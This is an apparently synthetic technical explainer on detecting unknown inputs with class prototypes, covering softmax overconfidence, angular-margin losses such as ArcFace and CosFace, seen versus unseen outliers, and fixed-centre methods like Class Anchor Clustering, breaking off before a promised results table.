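# Prototype-based detection of unknown inputs: angular margins, class centres and the gap between seen and unseen outliers

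## What is an unknown input, and how can class prototypes reveal one?

An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples and then assigns each new image to one of them. In use, it also receives images that belong to none of these classes. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, give the example of a model trained on existing lung data and then applied to a new disease such as COVID-19. The model has no label for the disease, so it can only assign one of its existing labels.

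Prototype-based detection is one way to identify such inputs. The network turns every input into a vector, and each known class has its own vector, called its prototype or class centre. The system rejects an input if its vector is too far from every prototype.

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution the classifier learned from, and so belongs to one of the classes it can label. Any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier. Outliers come in two kinds. A cat shown to a dog-breed classifier belongs to an unknown class, which the literature calls semantic shift. A pencil sketch of a poodle belongs to a known class but looks unusual, which is called covariate shift. According to Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, most work in the field aims for a classifier that can handle the sketch and reject the cat. Most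 of the outliers discussed below belong to unknown classes.

### Why an ordinary classifier cannot answer "none of these"

The last layer of an ordinary classifier computes one number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits l₁, …, l_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(l_k) / (exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_K))

Training minimises the cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The probabilities of the known classes add up to one for every input, so the network cannot assign any probability to "none of these". Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2, 0 and 0 give the first class the same probability, 79%, as logits of 10, 8 and 8. Softmax therefore discards any evidence in the overall level of the logits that the input fits no class.

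The obvious fix is to refuse to label any input whose largest probability falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, made this the standard baseline. They found that confidence was a poor measure of certainty but ranked inputs fairly well. When they fed random noise to a network trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, its average confidence was 91%. It was usually even more confident on real digits, so ranking inputs by confidence put a digit above a noise image about 90% of the time.

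A classifier's top score can also fail to separate known inputs from unknown ones. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) showed Devanagari characters to a digit classifier. Most of the characters got a high score for some digit, and a threshold strict enough to exclude them would have rejected most of the digits too. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects similar warnings from 2016 onwards, and *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) still treats overconfidence on OOD inputs as a problem to be solved.

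Part of the reason is geometric. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as an input moves away from the origin in almost every direction. ReLU units output the larger of zero and their input, so the network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others keeps widening and the probability of its class tends to 1. For example, logits of 1, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 58%. Multiplying the logits by five raises this to 98.7%, and multiplying them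 by ten raises it to 99.99%. The theorem needs only the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes within a region, and rescaling the softmax afterwards does not help.

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so no image is arbitrarily far away. The theorem explains a tendency, but not how often it matters in practice. The same paper proves that radial basis function networks do not have this tendency. Their logits are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training points, so every class gets a probability close to 1/K far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) avoids the problem by adding an extra class that provably dominates the original ones far from the training data.

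### Prototypes, distances and a threshold

A score that fades with distance is what prototypes offer. The distance in question is between embeddings: the embedding of an input is the vector z that the network computes for it just before the final decision. The simplest prototype for class k is the average μ_k of the embeddings of its training examples, and the nearest-centroid rule (also called nearest class mean) assigns an input to the class whose average is closest:

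label = the k that minimises d(z, μ_k)

Assigning each input to its nearest centroid does not by itself detect unknown inputs. Every point gets the label of the closest centroid, however far away that centroid is, and the regions assigned to the outer centroids extend indefinitely. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) illustrates this with three tidy clusters, whose labels the classifier still assigns to points far from all of them.

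Converting the distances into softmax probabilities can again produce high confidence for an input far from every class. For example, suppose two centroids lie on a line at 0 and 2, and the probability of each class is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance to its centroid. An input at 1.5 gets 73% for the second class. An input at 20 gets more than 99.99%, because its squared distances to the two centroids differ by much more. The distance to the nearest centroid is 0.5 for the first input and 18 for the second, so it shows that the second input is far from both classes.

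So the threshold has to go on the distance itself. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, did this in an algorithm they named Nearest Non-Outlier, and justified it with a quantity called open space risk. Open space is everything farther than some radius from every known training example. The risk is the share of the space labelled "known" that lies in open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

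Here f is the function that recognises a class, O is open space, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples. If the score falls with distance, a threshold confines the accepted region, and Bendale and Boult prove that some threshold reduces the open space risk to zero. They also warn that the system may generalise little or not at all at that threshold. For example, a detector that accepts only its own training examples has no open space risk, but it is useless because it rejects every new example of the classes it was trained on.

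In *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a network on MNIST digits together with one learned prototype per digit. Their outliers were the small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in the CIFAR-10 dataset. An ordinary softmax network, with its threshold set to accept 99.1% of digits, rejected only 25% of the photographs. When the threshold was set to reject 98% of the photographs, it also rejected a quarter of the digits. The prototype network, scored by distance from the prototypes, accepted 99.2% of digits and rejected 99.99% of photographs. When the same network used probabilities computed from those distances, it rejected 96.3% of photographs at the same acceptance rate. Most of the improvement therefore came with the change in training, and a smaller part with the choice of score.

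Telling digits from photographs, however, is about as easy as this task gets. Prototypes alone were also not enough, because the boundaries between nearest prototypes are still straight lines that divide up the entire space. The network needed an extra loss term that pulls each embedding towards its own prototype. This produces compactness, meaning tight clusters around the prototypes. A related property, dispersion, is how far apart the prototypes are.

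Many prototype methods measure nearness by angle instead of by straight-line distance. The cosine similarity of an embedding z and a prototype p is

cos(z, p) = (z · p) / (‖z‖ ‖p‖)

The cosine between an embedding and a prototype equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The score of an input is its highest cosine with any prototype. If the score reaches the threshold τ, the system accepts the input and assigns it the label of that prototype. Angular-margin losses suit this score because they reduce the correct class's score during training, so that embeddings must lie closer in angle to their own prototype. Dhamija and colleagues noticed that unknown inputs often have shorter embeddings than known ones, but the cosine ignores length and so cannot use this difference.

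### A worked example with three prototypes

In a simple example, three prototypes lie in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Two ID inputs have embeddings at 10 and 100 degrees, and two outliers have embeddings at 60 and 130 degrees. The threshold is 0.9.

| Input | Angle | Nearest prototype | Best cosine | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 10° | 0° | 0.985 | accept |
| ID | 100° | 120° | 0.940 | accept |
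| Outlier | 60° | 0° and 120° (tie) | 0.500 | reject |
| Outlier | 130° | 120° | 0.985 | accept |

The detector catches one outlier and misses the other. Moving the threshold would not fix this, because the missed outlier, at 130 degrees, is closer to a prototype than the ID input at 100 degrees. At a threshold of 0.95, the detector would reject the ID input and still accept the outlier. Only a different embedding could separate the two.

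Researchers usually want a measure that does not depend on one choice of threshold. One such measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random outlier, counting ties as half. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The example has four pairs to compare. The ID input at 10 degrees gets a more ID-like score than the outlier at 60 and ties with the one at 130. The ID input at 100 degrees gets a more ID-like score than the outlier at 60 but a less ID-like score than the one at 130. The AUROC is therefore 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%.

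The second common measure is FPR95, which *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) lists as "FPR at 95% TPR". It is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only two ID inputs, the detector must accept both to reach 95%, which puts the threshold at 0.940. It then also accepts one of the two outliers, so FPR95 is 50%.

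### Detection, open-set recognition, and near and far outliers

An OOD detector only has to accept or reject each input, while an open-set recognition system must also give each accepted input the right label. But Yang and colleagues argue in their survey that both fields tackle the same problem and differ mainly in their conventions. Open-set researchers split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown and discourage extra training data, while OOD researchers take their outliers from other datasets, allow extra data and cover a wider range of tasks. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) also names the benchmark setup as the main difference. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran methods from both fields on both kinds of benchmark and found that methods that did well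 on one tended to do well on the other.

The distinction still matters when you read a result, because an AUROC supports only a claim about detection. Suppose the ID input at 100 degrees really belongs to the class at 0 degrees. The system accepts it and labels it wrongly, yet the AUROC stays at 0.625 and FPR95 at 50%, because neither measure uses class labels. An open-set measure, the share of ID inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly, drops from 100% to 50%. For this reason Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, "vigorously discourage" the use of AUROC for open-set work.

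Some outliers are also harder to detect than others. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the known classes and far-OOD inputs do not, though there is no sharp boundary between the two. In one test by Bisgin and colleagues, the known classes were all the types of dog in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A plain softmax network trained only on the dogs reached an AUROC of 0.881 against devices, vehicles and food, and 0.781 against other four-legged animals.

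These ideas are older than deep learning. Nearest-mean classification is a classic pattern-recognition method, and learning vector quantization, associated with Teuvo Kohonen, replaced plain averages with prototypes that move during training. Chow worked out optimal rules for refusing to classify an input, but they deal with inputs that fall between known classes. They would reject the outlier at 60 degrees as ambiguous but would not reject the one at 130. Face-recognition researchers encountered the problem of unknown people early on, and according to Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer and colleagues were the first to formalize open-set recognition. Bendale and Boult then applied the idea to class means in 2014. A year later Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2015), in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, compared one global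 threshold with a separate threshold for each prototype's region, and found that separate thresholds help simple prototype classifiers most. The 2018 digit experiment by Yang and colleagues was, to their knowledge, the first to combine prototype classifiers with deep convolutional networks.

### Seen and unseen outliers

An outlier is seen if its class or dataset supplied outliers for training or tuning the detector. It is unseen if its class or dataset supplied nothing for either. Suppose a dog classifier trains on a thousand photographs of horses as examples of things to reject. A new photograph of another horse is still a seen outlier, because its class supplied outliers for training. A photograph of a toaster is an unseen outlier if training and tuning included no toasters.

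The status therefore depends on both the detector and the source, and it can change while the test images stay the same. In the dog test, Bisgin and colleagues also trained a network on images of the other four-legged animals, with a loss that rewards equal probabilities for all dog classes on these images (a form of outlier exposure). The training and test images showed the same classes of animal but were different photographs. AUROC on the animals rose from 0.781 to 0.993.

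Outliers used for tuning also count as seen, though this is easier to overlook than their use in training. The same study tested OpenMax, a method that models how far embeddings usually lie from their class mean, and chose its settings on validation images that included the extra animals. Those animals are therefore seen outliers for OpenMax, even when the underlying network never trained on them.

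In open-set research, Dhamija and colleagues use "background" or "known unknown" for classes that supply examples to reject during training, and "unknown unknown" for classes that appear only at test time. Bisgin and colleagues call the two groups "negative" and "unknown". The first group yields seen outliers, and the second normally yields unseen ones. But the usual definitions cover only training, so if someone uses an unknown unknown class to choose a threshold, its images become seen outliers.

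The terms also vary between sources. Geng and colleagues add "unknown known" classes, for which the system has a description, such as a list of attributes, but no examples. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "known unknowns" differently, to mean the general situation in which a model allows for classes outside its training set.

In *LORD*, Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023) run a "biased" evaluation on known unknown and unknown unknown classes together, and an "unbiased" one without the known unknown classes. They warn that the biased results look too optimistic for any application that will mostly receive new kinds of input.

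Their study also includes a case that the definitions do not settle. They took their unknown classes from the CIFAR-100 dataset and their embeddings from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They grant that this pretraining had already exposed the network to all the CIFAR-100 classes, but defend the setup on the grounds that the image resolutions differ a lot, later fine-tuning makes a network forget, and the classifier on top was never trained on ImageNet. This defence is fair for the classifier but weaker for the embedding, which is where the prototypes sit. The CIFAR-100 classes were never used as examples to reject, but they helped to shape the space in which the detector measures distance, so a good score on them is weaker evidence about classes that are new to the whole system.

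## What does an angular margin do to the embedding space?

Angular-margin losses come from face recognition, where a system must often compare photographs of people who were not in its training data. They build on the softmax classifier, whose last layer holds one vector per class that can serve as a prototype.

### From logits to angles

The last layer computes the logit of class k from the embedding z as

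l_k = w_k · z + b_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_k + b_k

Here w_k is the learned weight vector for class k, b_k is the bias, and θ_k is the angle between w_k and z. The logit depends on the lengths of w_k and z, the bias and the angle. A cosine score at test time uses only the angle, so training and testing depend on different quantities.

Three changes remove everything except the angle. Set every bias to zero, divide every weight vector by its length, and rescale every embedding to the same length s. Each logit then becomes

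l_k = s cos θ_k

and the cross-entropy for an input of class y becomes

L = −log [ exp(s cos θ_y) / Σ_k exp(s cos θ_k) ]

This loss is the normalised softmax. All embeddings now lie on a sphere of radius s, and the largest logit belongs to the class whose weight vector is closest in angle. The weight vectors therefore act as prototypes, and the network learns them together with the embedding.

Fixing the length of the embeddings prevents the network from reducing the loss just by making them longer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, point out that an ordinary network can do this for easy inputs instead of improving their angles. An input might be 40 degrees from its own prototype and 70 degrees from the only other one. If its embedding has length 5, the loss is 0.11. Doubling the length to 10 reduces the loss to 0.014 without changing the cosine score. When Wang and colleagues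 normalised the embeddings as well as the weights, accuracy on MegaFace, a test of finding the right person among a million other faces, rose from 75.1% to 77.1%.

### How large should the scale be?

Cosines only range from −1 to 1, so the softmax needs the scale s to produce confident probabilities. With ten classes and s = 1, an embedding that lies exactly on its prototype and at right angles to the other nine gets a probability of 23% for its own class.

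Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *AdaCos*, derived a rule for choosing s. While training on faces, they observed that the angles between an embedding and the prototypes of the wrong classes stay close to 90 degrees, where the cosine is zero. Each of the C − 1 wrong classes then adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator, and the probability of the correct class is

p = exp(s cos θ) / (exp(s cos θ) + C − 1)

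They wanted p to change fastest at 45 degrees, the middle of the range from 0 to 90. The steepest point of the curve lies close to p = 1/2, which requires s cos 45° = log(C − 1), or

s ≈ √2 log(C − 1)

This gives about 3.1 for 10 classes, 6.5 for 100 and 9.8 for 1,000. It breaks down for two classes, where it gives zero.

The scale s can be too small or too large. With 20,000 classes and s = 10, the formula for p gives only 52% for an embedding exactly on its prototype, so the loss keeps penalising an input whose angle cannot improve. With 2,000 classes and s = 64, the formula gives 97% for an embedding 80 degrees from its own prototype, so the loss hardly corrects it. The full AdaCos method, which uses no margin, recomputes s at every training step from the median angle between the embeddings and their own prototypes. As the embeddings get closer to their prototypes, s falls, so the loss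 keeps correcting them.

### Three ways to add a margin

Under the normalised softmax, an input counts as correct as soon as its own prototype is nearer than any other, even by a fraction of a degree. The margin losses make this harder by replacing cos θ_y, for the correct class only, with a smaller number g(θ_y):

L = −log [ exp(s g(θ_y)) / (exp(s g(θ_y)) + Σ_{k≠y} exp(s cos θ_k)) ]

SphereFace uses g(θ) = cos(mθ), CosFace uses cos θ − m, and ArcFace uses cos(θ + m). The margin m is a multiplier in SphereFace, a difference in cosine in CosFace and an angle in radians in ArcFace, so its values are not comparable across the three. The original SphereFace does not fix the length of the embedding, so ‖z‖ takes the place of s.

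With two classes, each loss has two decision boundaries, one for the training inputs of each class, with a gap between them. The table gives the width of this gap along the arc between the prototypes, for prototypes 110 degrees apart and 60 degrees apart.

| Loss | Boundary for class 1 | Gap at 110° | Gap at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised softmax | θ₁ = θ₂ | 0° | 0° |
| SphereFace, m = 4 | 4θ₁ = θ₂ | 66° | 36° |
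| CosFace, m = 0.35 | cos θ₁ − 0.35 = cos θ₂ | 24.7° | 41.0° |
| ArcFace, m = 0.5 | θ₁ + 0.5 = θ₂ | 28.6° | 28.6° |

*SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) aims to recognise people who do not appear in the training data. This requires the largest angle between two photographs of the same person to be smaller than the smallest angle between photographs of different people. If two prototypes are an angle φ apart, the region of each class extends φ/(m + 1) towards the other prototype and φ/(m − 1) away from it. The sum of these two angles must be no larger than the gap between the two regions, which is φ(m − 1)/(m + 1). This gives m² − 4m + 1 ≥ 0, so m must be at least 2 + √3, or about 3.73, and the paper uses m = 4.

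However, SphereFace was hard to train. The cosine of 4θ falls only until θ reaches 45 degrees and then rises again, so Liu and colleagues had to replace it beyond that point with a piecewise function that keeps falling. They also had to use the ordinary softmax loss to help with training. In *SphereFace Revived* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021), several of the same researchers acknowledge "severe training instability" and offer a more stable version, SphereFace-R.

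A second weakness of SphereFace is that its angular gap shrinks as two prototypes get closer, so people who look alike get the least separation. CosFace subtracts a constant from the cosine instead, which gives every pair the same cosine margin and needs no piecewise function. The angular gap still varies, as the table shows, but it is wider for close prototypes.

*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) adds the margin to the angle itself, which makes the gap the same everywhere. The team also wanted a loss that trains stably without the ordinary softmax loss beside it. They found that SphereFace also trains without difficulty if m is reduced to 1.35. Computing the angle directly makes this value possible, because m then need not be a whole number.

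### One input under each loss

Suppose s = 10 and the input is the same as before, 40 degrees from its own prototype and 70 degrees from the other. The other class has a logit of 10 × cos 70° = 3.42 under every loss. The last column is the rate, per radian, at which the loss falls as the input turns towards its own prototype while its angle to the other stays fixed.

| Loss | Correct logit | Probability | Loss | Gradient |
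|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 7.66 | 0.986 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| CosFace, m = 0.35 | 4.16 | 0.677 | 0.39 | 2.08 |
| ArcFace, m = 0.5 | 3.64 | 0.555 | 0.59 | 4.14 |

Without a margin, the network has almost nothing left to learn from this input. CosFace makes the gradient about 23 times as large, and ArcFace about 45 times. Most of the increase comes from the gradient's factor 1 − p, which is 0.014 without a margin and 0.445 with ArcFace.

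The gradient turns the embedding towards its own prototype, which produces compactness, and away from the other prototype, which produces dispersion. It also turns the prototypes themselves. If the angle to the other prototype stayed at 70 degrees, the input would have to come within 11.4 degrees of its own prototype before the ArcFace loss fell to 0.014. The margin in SphereFace with m = 4 is harsher. The logit for the correct class is 10 × cos 160° = −9.40, and the loss is 12.8.

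The system can't use the margin at test time, because applying it requires knowing the correct class. It scores every input by its plain cosine, so an input at 40° to a class centre scores cos 40° = 0.766 whichever loss was used in training. A margin can only change the score by changing the network during training.

### What happens to the angles in a trained network

Deng and colleagues measured how far the angles move. They trained on CASIA, a collection of half a million photographs of about 10,000 people, and tested on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), after removing anyone who appeared in both. The last column of the table is for a loss with no margin but an added penalty on the angle between each embedding and its own prototype.

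| Average angle | No margin | ArcFace | Angle penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight vector to mean embedding of its class | 44.3° | 14.3° | 8.8° |
| Training image to its class mean | 50.5° | 38.5° | 17.5° |
| Class mean to nearest other mean, training people | 59.2° | 65.8° | 24.1° |
| Test image to its class mean | 34.0° | 28.1° | 12.9° |
| Class mean to nearest other mean, test people | 65.6° | 66.6° | 26.3° |

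Without an angular margin, the weight vector of a class lies 44 degrees from the average of that class's embeddings. Either vector can serve as the class prototype, but at that angle an input can be close to one and far from the other. With ArcFace, which adds an angular margin, the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

The angle penalty produces far tighter classes than ArcFace, but it also brings them close together. A model trained with it was 98.75% accurate at deciding whether two LFW photographs show the same person, against 99.53% for ArcFace. How tight the classes are therefore matters only relative to the distance between them.

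The effect is also weaker on people who were not in the training set. ArcFace tightened the classes by 12 degrees on the training set but by 6 degrees on the test set. It moved neighbouring classes almost 7 degrees further apart on the training set but 1 degree on the test set.

### Too much margin, or too little scale

A larger margin helps only up to a point. When Wang and colleagues raised the CosFace margin from zero, accuracy on LFW and on a set of YouTube videos improved until m = 0.35 and then levelled off. Above 0.45 the network failed to converge. Part of the limit is geometric. An embedding on its own prototype has a cosine of 1 with that prototype, so it can satisfy the margin only if its cosine with the nearest other prototype is at most 1 − m. For eight classes spread evenly round a circle, m can be at most 1 − cos 45°, or about 0.29. Spaces with more dimensions allow a larger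 margin, but training fails well below the theoretical limit.

Below that point, the exact margin may matter little. Deng and colleagues tried ArcFace margins from 0.40 to 0.55, and accuracy varied by less than a quarter of a percentage point on each of three face datasets.

The margin also has to suit the scale. Zhang and colleagues warn that training has difficulty converging with an ArcFace margin of 1.0, based on curves for s = 30. With 2,000 classes at that scale, an input 30 degrees from its prototype gets a probability above 99.9% at m = 0.5 but only 0.2% at m = 1.0. A very large scale weakens the pressure to move inputs closer to their prototypes, which helps to explain why CosFace and ArcFace could both use s = 64. At that scale with 2,000 classes, the probability reaches one half at 83 degrees without a margin and at 54.5 degrees with an ArcFace margin of 0.5.

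If a smaller scale and a larger margin do much the same thing, a good scale might make the margin unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models with several losses on the same faces. On LFW, AdaCos reached 99.60% with the fixed scale from their rule and 99.71% with a scale that adapts during training, while ArcFace, with s = 30 and m = 0.5, reached 99.45%. On MegaFace with a million distractors, fixed AdaCos and ArcFace both reached about 96.9%, and adaptive AdaCos reached 97.4%. So the benefit seems to come from continuing to push on the angles during training, and a margin is one of several ways to do that.

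Large face-recognition models are still trained with margin losses, and convergence is still a problem. *LVFace* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that transformers train unstably when losses such as ArcFace are applied to them without changes. Its solution is to train in three stages with variants of the CosFace loss. The first stage compares each face with only a tenth of the other identities, and the last compares it with all of them.

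### Where do unknown inputs land?

These losses control how close training images come to the prototype of their own class and how far they stay from those of the other known classes. They contain no term for inputs from unknown classes, so they do not constrain where those inputs fall in the embedding space.

Suppose an outlier in the worked example lies 30 degrees from a prototype. Its score is cos 30° = 0.866, higher than the ID input's 0.766, so any threshold that accepts the ID input also accepts the outlier.

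More training with a margin might bring the ID input to 15 degrees from its prototype, where it would score 0.966. If the outlier stayed where it was, a threshold of 0.9 would then separate the two. The argument for margins in OOD detection is that tighter classes allow a stricter threshold, which accepts less of the space. On a sphere in three dimensions, narrowing the accepted region from 40 to 15 degrees around a prototype reduces its share of the surface from 11.7% to 1.7%.

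An angular margin may also move outliers, because the same network embeds known and unknown inputs. A change that pulls dogs towards the dog prototype may also pull in wolves, even if wolves are an unknown class. If the network discards the information that distinguishes the two animals, no score computed from the embedding can tell them apart.

The success of margins in face recognition does not settle this question, because the task is different. "Open-set" face recognition usually means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, when neither shows anyone from the training set. After training, Deng and colleagues discard the last layer, including the prototypes, and compare the photographs' embeddings directly. The embeddings of a new person's photographs must lie close to each other and far from those of other test subjects. They can cluster around the prototype of someone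 in the training set without harming face recognition, but a prototype-based OOD detector would then accept them all as known.

Cevikalp, Yavuz and Saribas (2023) go further in *Deep Uniformly Distributed Centers on a Hypersphere for Open Set Recognition*, arguing that normalisation itself causes trouble because it forces known and unknown inputs onto the same sphere, where they overlap. Their method keeps the prototypes on a sphere but lets the embeddings have any length, and scores inputs by straight-line distance. The argument fits Dhamija and colleagues' observation that unknown inputs have shorter embeddings. However, Cevikalp and colleagues illustrate the overlap only with a schematic drawing and test ArcFace and CosFace only on known classes, so they have not measured how much the overlap harms detection.

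How well a margin loss separates outliers depends heavily on the type of outlier. Wahd (2024), in *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and scored inputs by their highest cosine with any weight vector. The ArcFace network reached an AUROC of 0.999 against random noise, but 0.878 against the photographs of CIFAR-100. For CosFace the figures were 1.000 and 0.844. These networks had trained on no outliers, so they kept the noise away from the prototypes as a by-product of learning the known classes.

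### Adding a place for unknown inputs

One way to fill the gap in the loss is to add a term for unknown inputs. Liu, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Learning Large Margin Sparse Embeddings for Open Set Medical Diagnosis*, do this with their Open Margin Cosine Loss. They begin with a CosFace-style loss, let the network learn the scale s, and add an extra class whose logit is always s × t, where t is a constant. For a training image, the probability of the correct class becomes

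exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / [ exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + exp(s t) + Σ_{k≠y} exp(s cos θ_k) ]

An image now has to beat the fixed value t as well as the other classes. The second addition is a set of random points on the sphere, which stand in for unknown inputs. For each of these the loss rewards a high probability of the extra class:

exp(s t) / [ exp(s t) + Σ_k exp(s cos θ_k) ]

The full loss combines both parts with the plain normalised softmax. At test time the system rejects an input if its highest probability for a known class is too low.

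Liu and colleagues tested the method on BloodMnist, a set of 17,092 microscope images of eight kinds of blood cell. They treated four kinds as known and four as unknown, and averaged the results over five random splits. The baseline AUROC was 84.7%. Adding the margin, threshold and learned scale raised it to 85.4%, adding only the random points raised it to 86.8%, and adding all of them raised it to 88.6%. Accuracy on the known cells was 98.3% in all four cases. Because the margin was added together with the threshold and the learned scale, its share of the 0.7-point gain is unclear.

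It is unclear whether the margin lowered the correct class's score. Liu and colleagues report m = −0.1, and a negative m raises that score in the printed formula, though the code may use a different sign convention. They also chose m and t by experiment and plot their effect on BloodMnist itself, so the unknown cells may count as seen outliers.

In 512 dimensions, the usual embedding size for the ResNet18 network that Liu and colleagues used, a random direction nearly always lies between 85 and 95 degrees from any given prototype. The random points therefore represent outliers that resemble none of the classes. With t = 0.1, the extra class can win only where every prototype is more than 84 degrees away, so an outlier 30 degrees from a prototype would still be classified as a known cell. Because the points enter the network at its last layer, they can move the prototypes and the scale but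 do not directly train the earlier layers, which determine where an image lands in the embedding space. Performance fell when Liu and colleagues used five random points per training image instead of one.

### A margin loss at sea

*Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues, 2025) tested ArcFace on plankton images. Automatic cameras in the Baltic Sea photograph plankton, but they also capture bubbles, fish eggs and species the classifier has never learned. One dataset has 24,123 zooplankton images, with 12 known classes in each test, and the other has 63,074 phytoplankton images, with 40 known classes. The researchers repeated each test five times, leaving out different classes as unknown each time.

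At test time, their ArcFace system uses cosine similarity to compare each new image with every image in a gallery of 100 examples per known class. These examples in effect serve as the class prototypes, instead of the weight vectors. The system gives the new image the label of the most similar example, or rejects the image if that similarity is below a threshold.

The training settings were unusual, with s = 2.39 and m = 0.95. The AdaCos rule gives a scale of 3.4 for 12 classes. With the training settings used, even an embedding exactly on its prototype and at right angles to the other prototypes would get a training probability of only 27% for its class. The network still labelled 98.7% of known zooplankton correctly before any rejection, so a margin close to 1 does not always prevent learning.

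The study compared ArcFace with OpenMax and with Class Anchored Clustering (CAC), which trains embeddings to cluster around fixed centres and measures straight-line distance. The table shows the share of known images that the system accepted and labelled correctly, and the share of unknown images that it rejected. The ± figures are standard deviations over the five tests. Both methods used a ResNet18 network.

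| Plankton and threshold | ArcFace, known | ArcFace, unknown | CAC, known | CAC, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zooplankton, one threshold | 93.8% | 72.4 ± 19.4% | 96.1% | 75.9 ± 18.3% |
| Zooplankton, one per class | 96.2% | 64.4 ± 20.4% | 96.0% | 73.5 ± 19.3% |
| Phytoplankton, one threshold | 93.2% | 73.7 ± 10.2% | 95.0% | 72.9 ± 8.1% |
| Phytoplankton, one per class | 92.2% | 80.1 ± 7.4% | 93.3% | 70.2 ± 7.7% |

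CAC was generally the most accurate overall, though ArcFace rejected more of the unknown phytoplankton. Most of the differences between the two are small relative to the spread in results. Which classes were unknown mattered more than the choice between these methods, especially for zooplankton. The study did not test the ArcFace system without a margin, so it cannot show how much the margin contributed.

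These figures also do not measure performance on unseen outliers. Kareinen and colleagues chose their thresholds on validation images that included unknown classes, so most of the unknown plankton were seen outliers. The five rarest zooplankton classes were unseen because they were added only for the final test, but the results do not list them separately.

Even with this advantage, ArcFace accepted between 20% and 36% of the unknown images. For zooplankton, the best single threshold on the validation images was a cosine close to 1. ArcFace therefore accepted an image only if its embedding pointed in almost the same direction as that of a gallery example, yet about 28% of the unknown images met this condition.

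## Where should prototypes sit, and how many does a class need?

A detector can get its prototypes in three ways. The network can learn them by gradient descent along with its other weights, as ArcFace and CosFace do. The training program can compute each one as an average of its class's embeddings. Or the designer can fix them before training, so that only the embeddings move.

Training places a learned prototype wherever it lowers the loss, which can be far from the middle of its class, as in the face-recognition network that Deng and colleagues trained without a margin. A prototype computed as the average of its class is in the middle by definition, but it moves whenever the network changes, and averaging does not keep classes apart. Fixed prototypes can be as far apart as geometry allows, but the designer must choose their positions without knowing which classes look alike.

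### Fixed centres against learned ones

Class Anchor Clustering (CAC), which the plankton study compared with ArcFace, fixes its class centres in advance. The network in *Class Anchor Clustering* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2020) outputs one number for each of its N known classes, so the embedding has N dimensions. The centre of class 1 lies on the first axis at a distance of 10 from the origin, the centre of class 2 lies at the same distance on the second axis, and so on. Any two centres are therefore 10√2, or about 14.1, apart.

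If d_j is the straight-line distance from an image's embedding to the centre of class j, the loss for an image of class y is

L = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(d_y − d_j)) + λ d_y

with λ = 0.1. The logarithm rewards an embedding for being nearer to its own centre than to any other, but like the softmax it uses only differences. With two classes, an embedding at distances 3 and 13 from the centres gives it a value of 0.00005, and so does an embedding at distances 20 and 30. The term λ d_y adds 0.3 in the first case and 2.0 in the second, so training keeps pulling the distant embedding inwards. On CIFAR-10, with six classes known and four unknown, the logarithm alone gave an AUROC of 73.9%, the distance alone gave 75.1%, and the two together gave 80.3%.

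At test time, CAC gives each class a rejection score, which is d_j times one minus the softmax probability computed from the negative distances. It rejects an image if every class's score is above a threshold. Rejection does not always become more likely the further an input lies from the centres, although Miller and colleagues argue that it does, and the reason is that the probability can outweigh the distance. In the two-class example, the embedding at distances 20 and 30 has a lowest score of 0.0009, while one at distances 6 and 11 has a lowest score of 0.040, so CAC would reject the nearer input first.

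To test whether fixing the centres helps, the team also trained CAC and Center Loss with centres that moved during training. Center Loss is a face-recognition loss that combines cross-entropy with a pull towards a class centre. The table gives the AUROC in per cent. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the known classes are vehicles and the unknown classes are animals.

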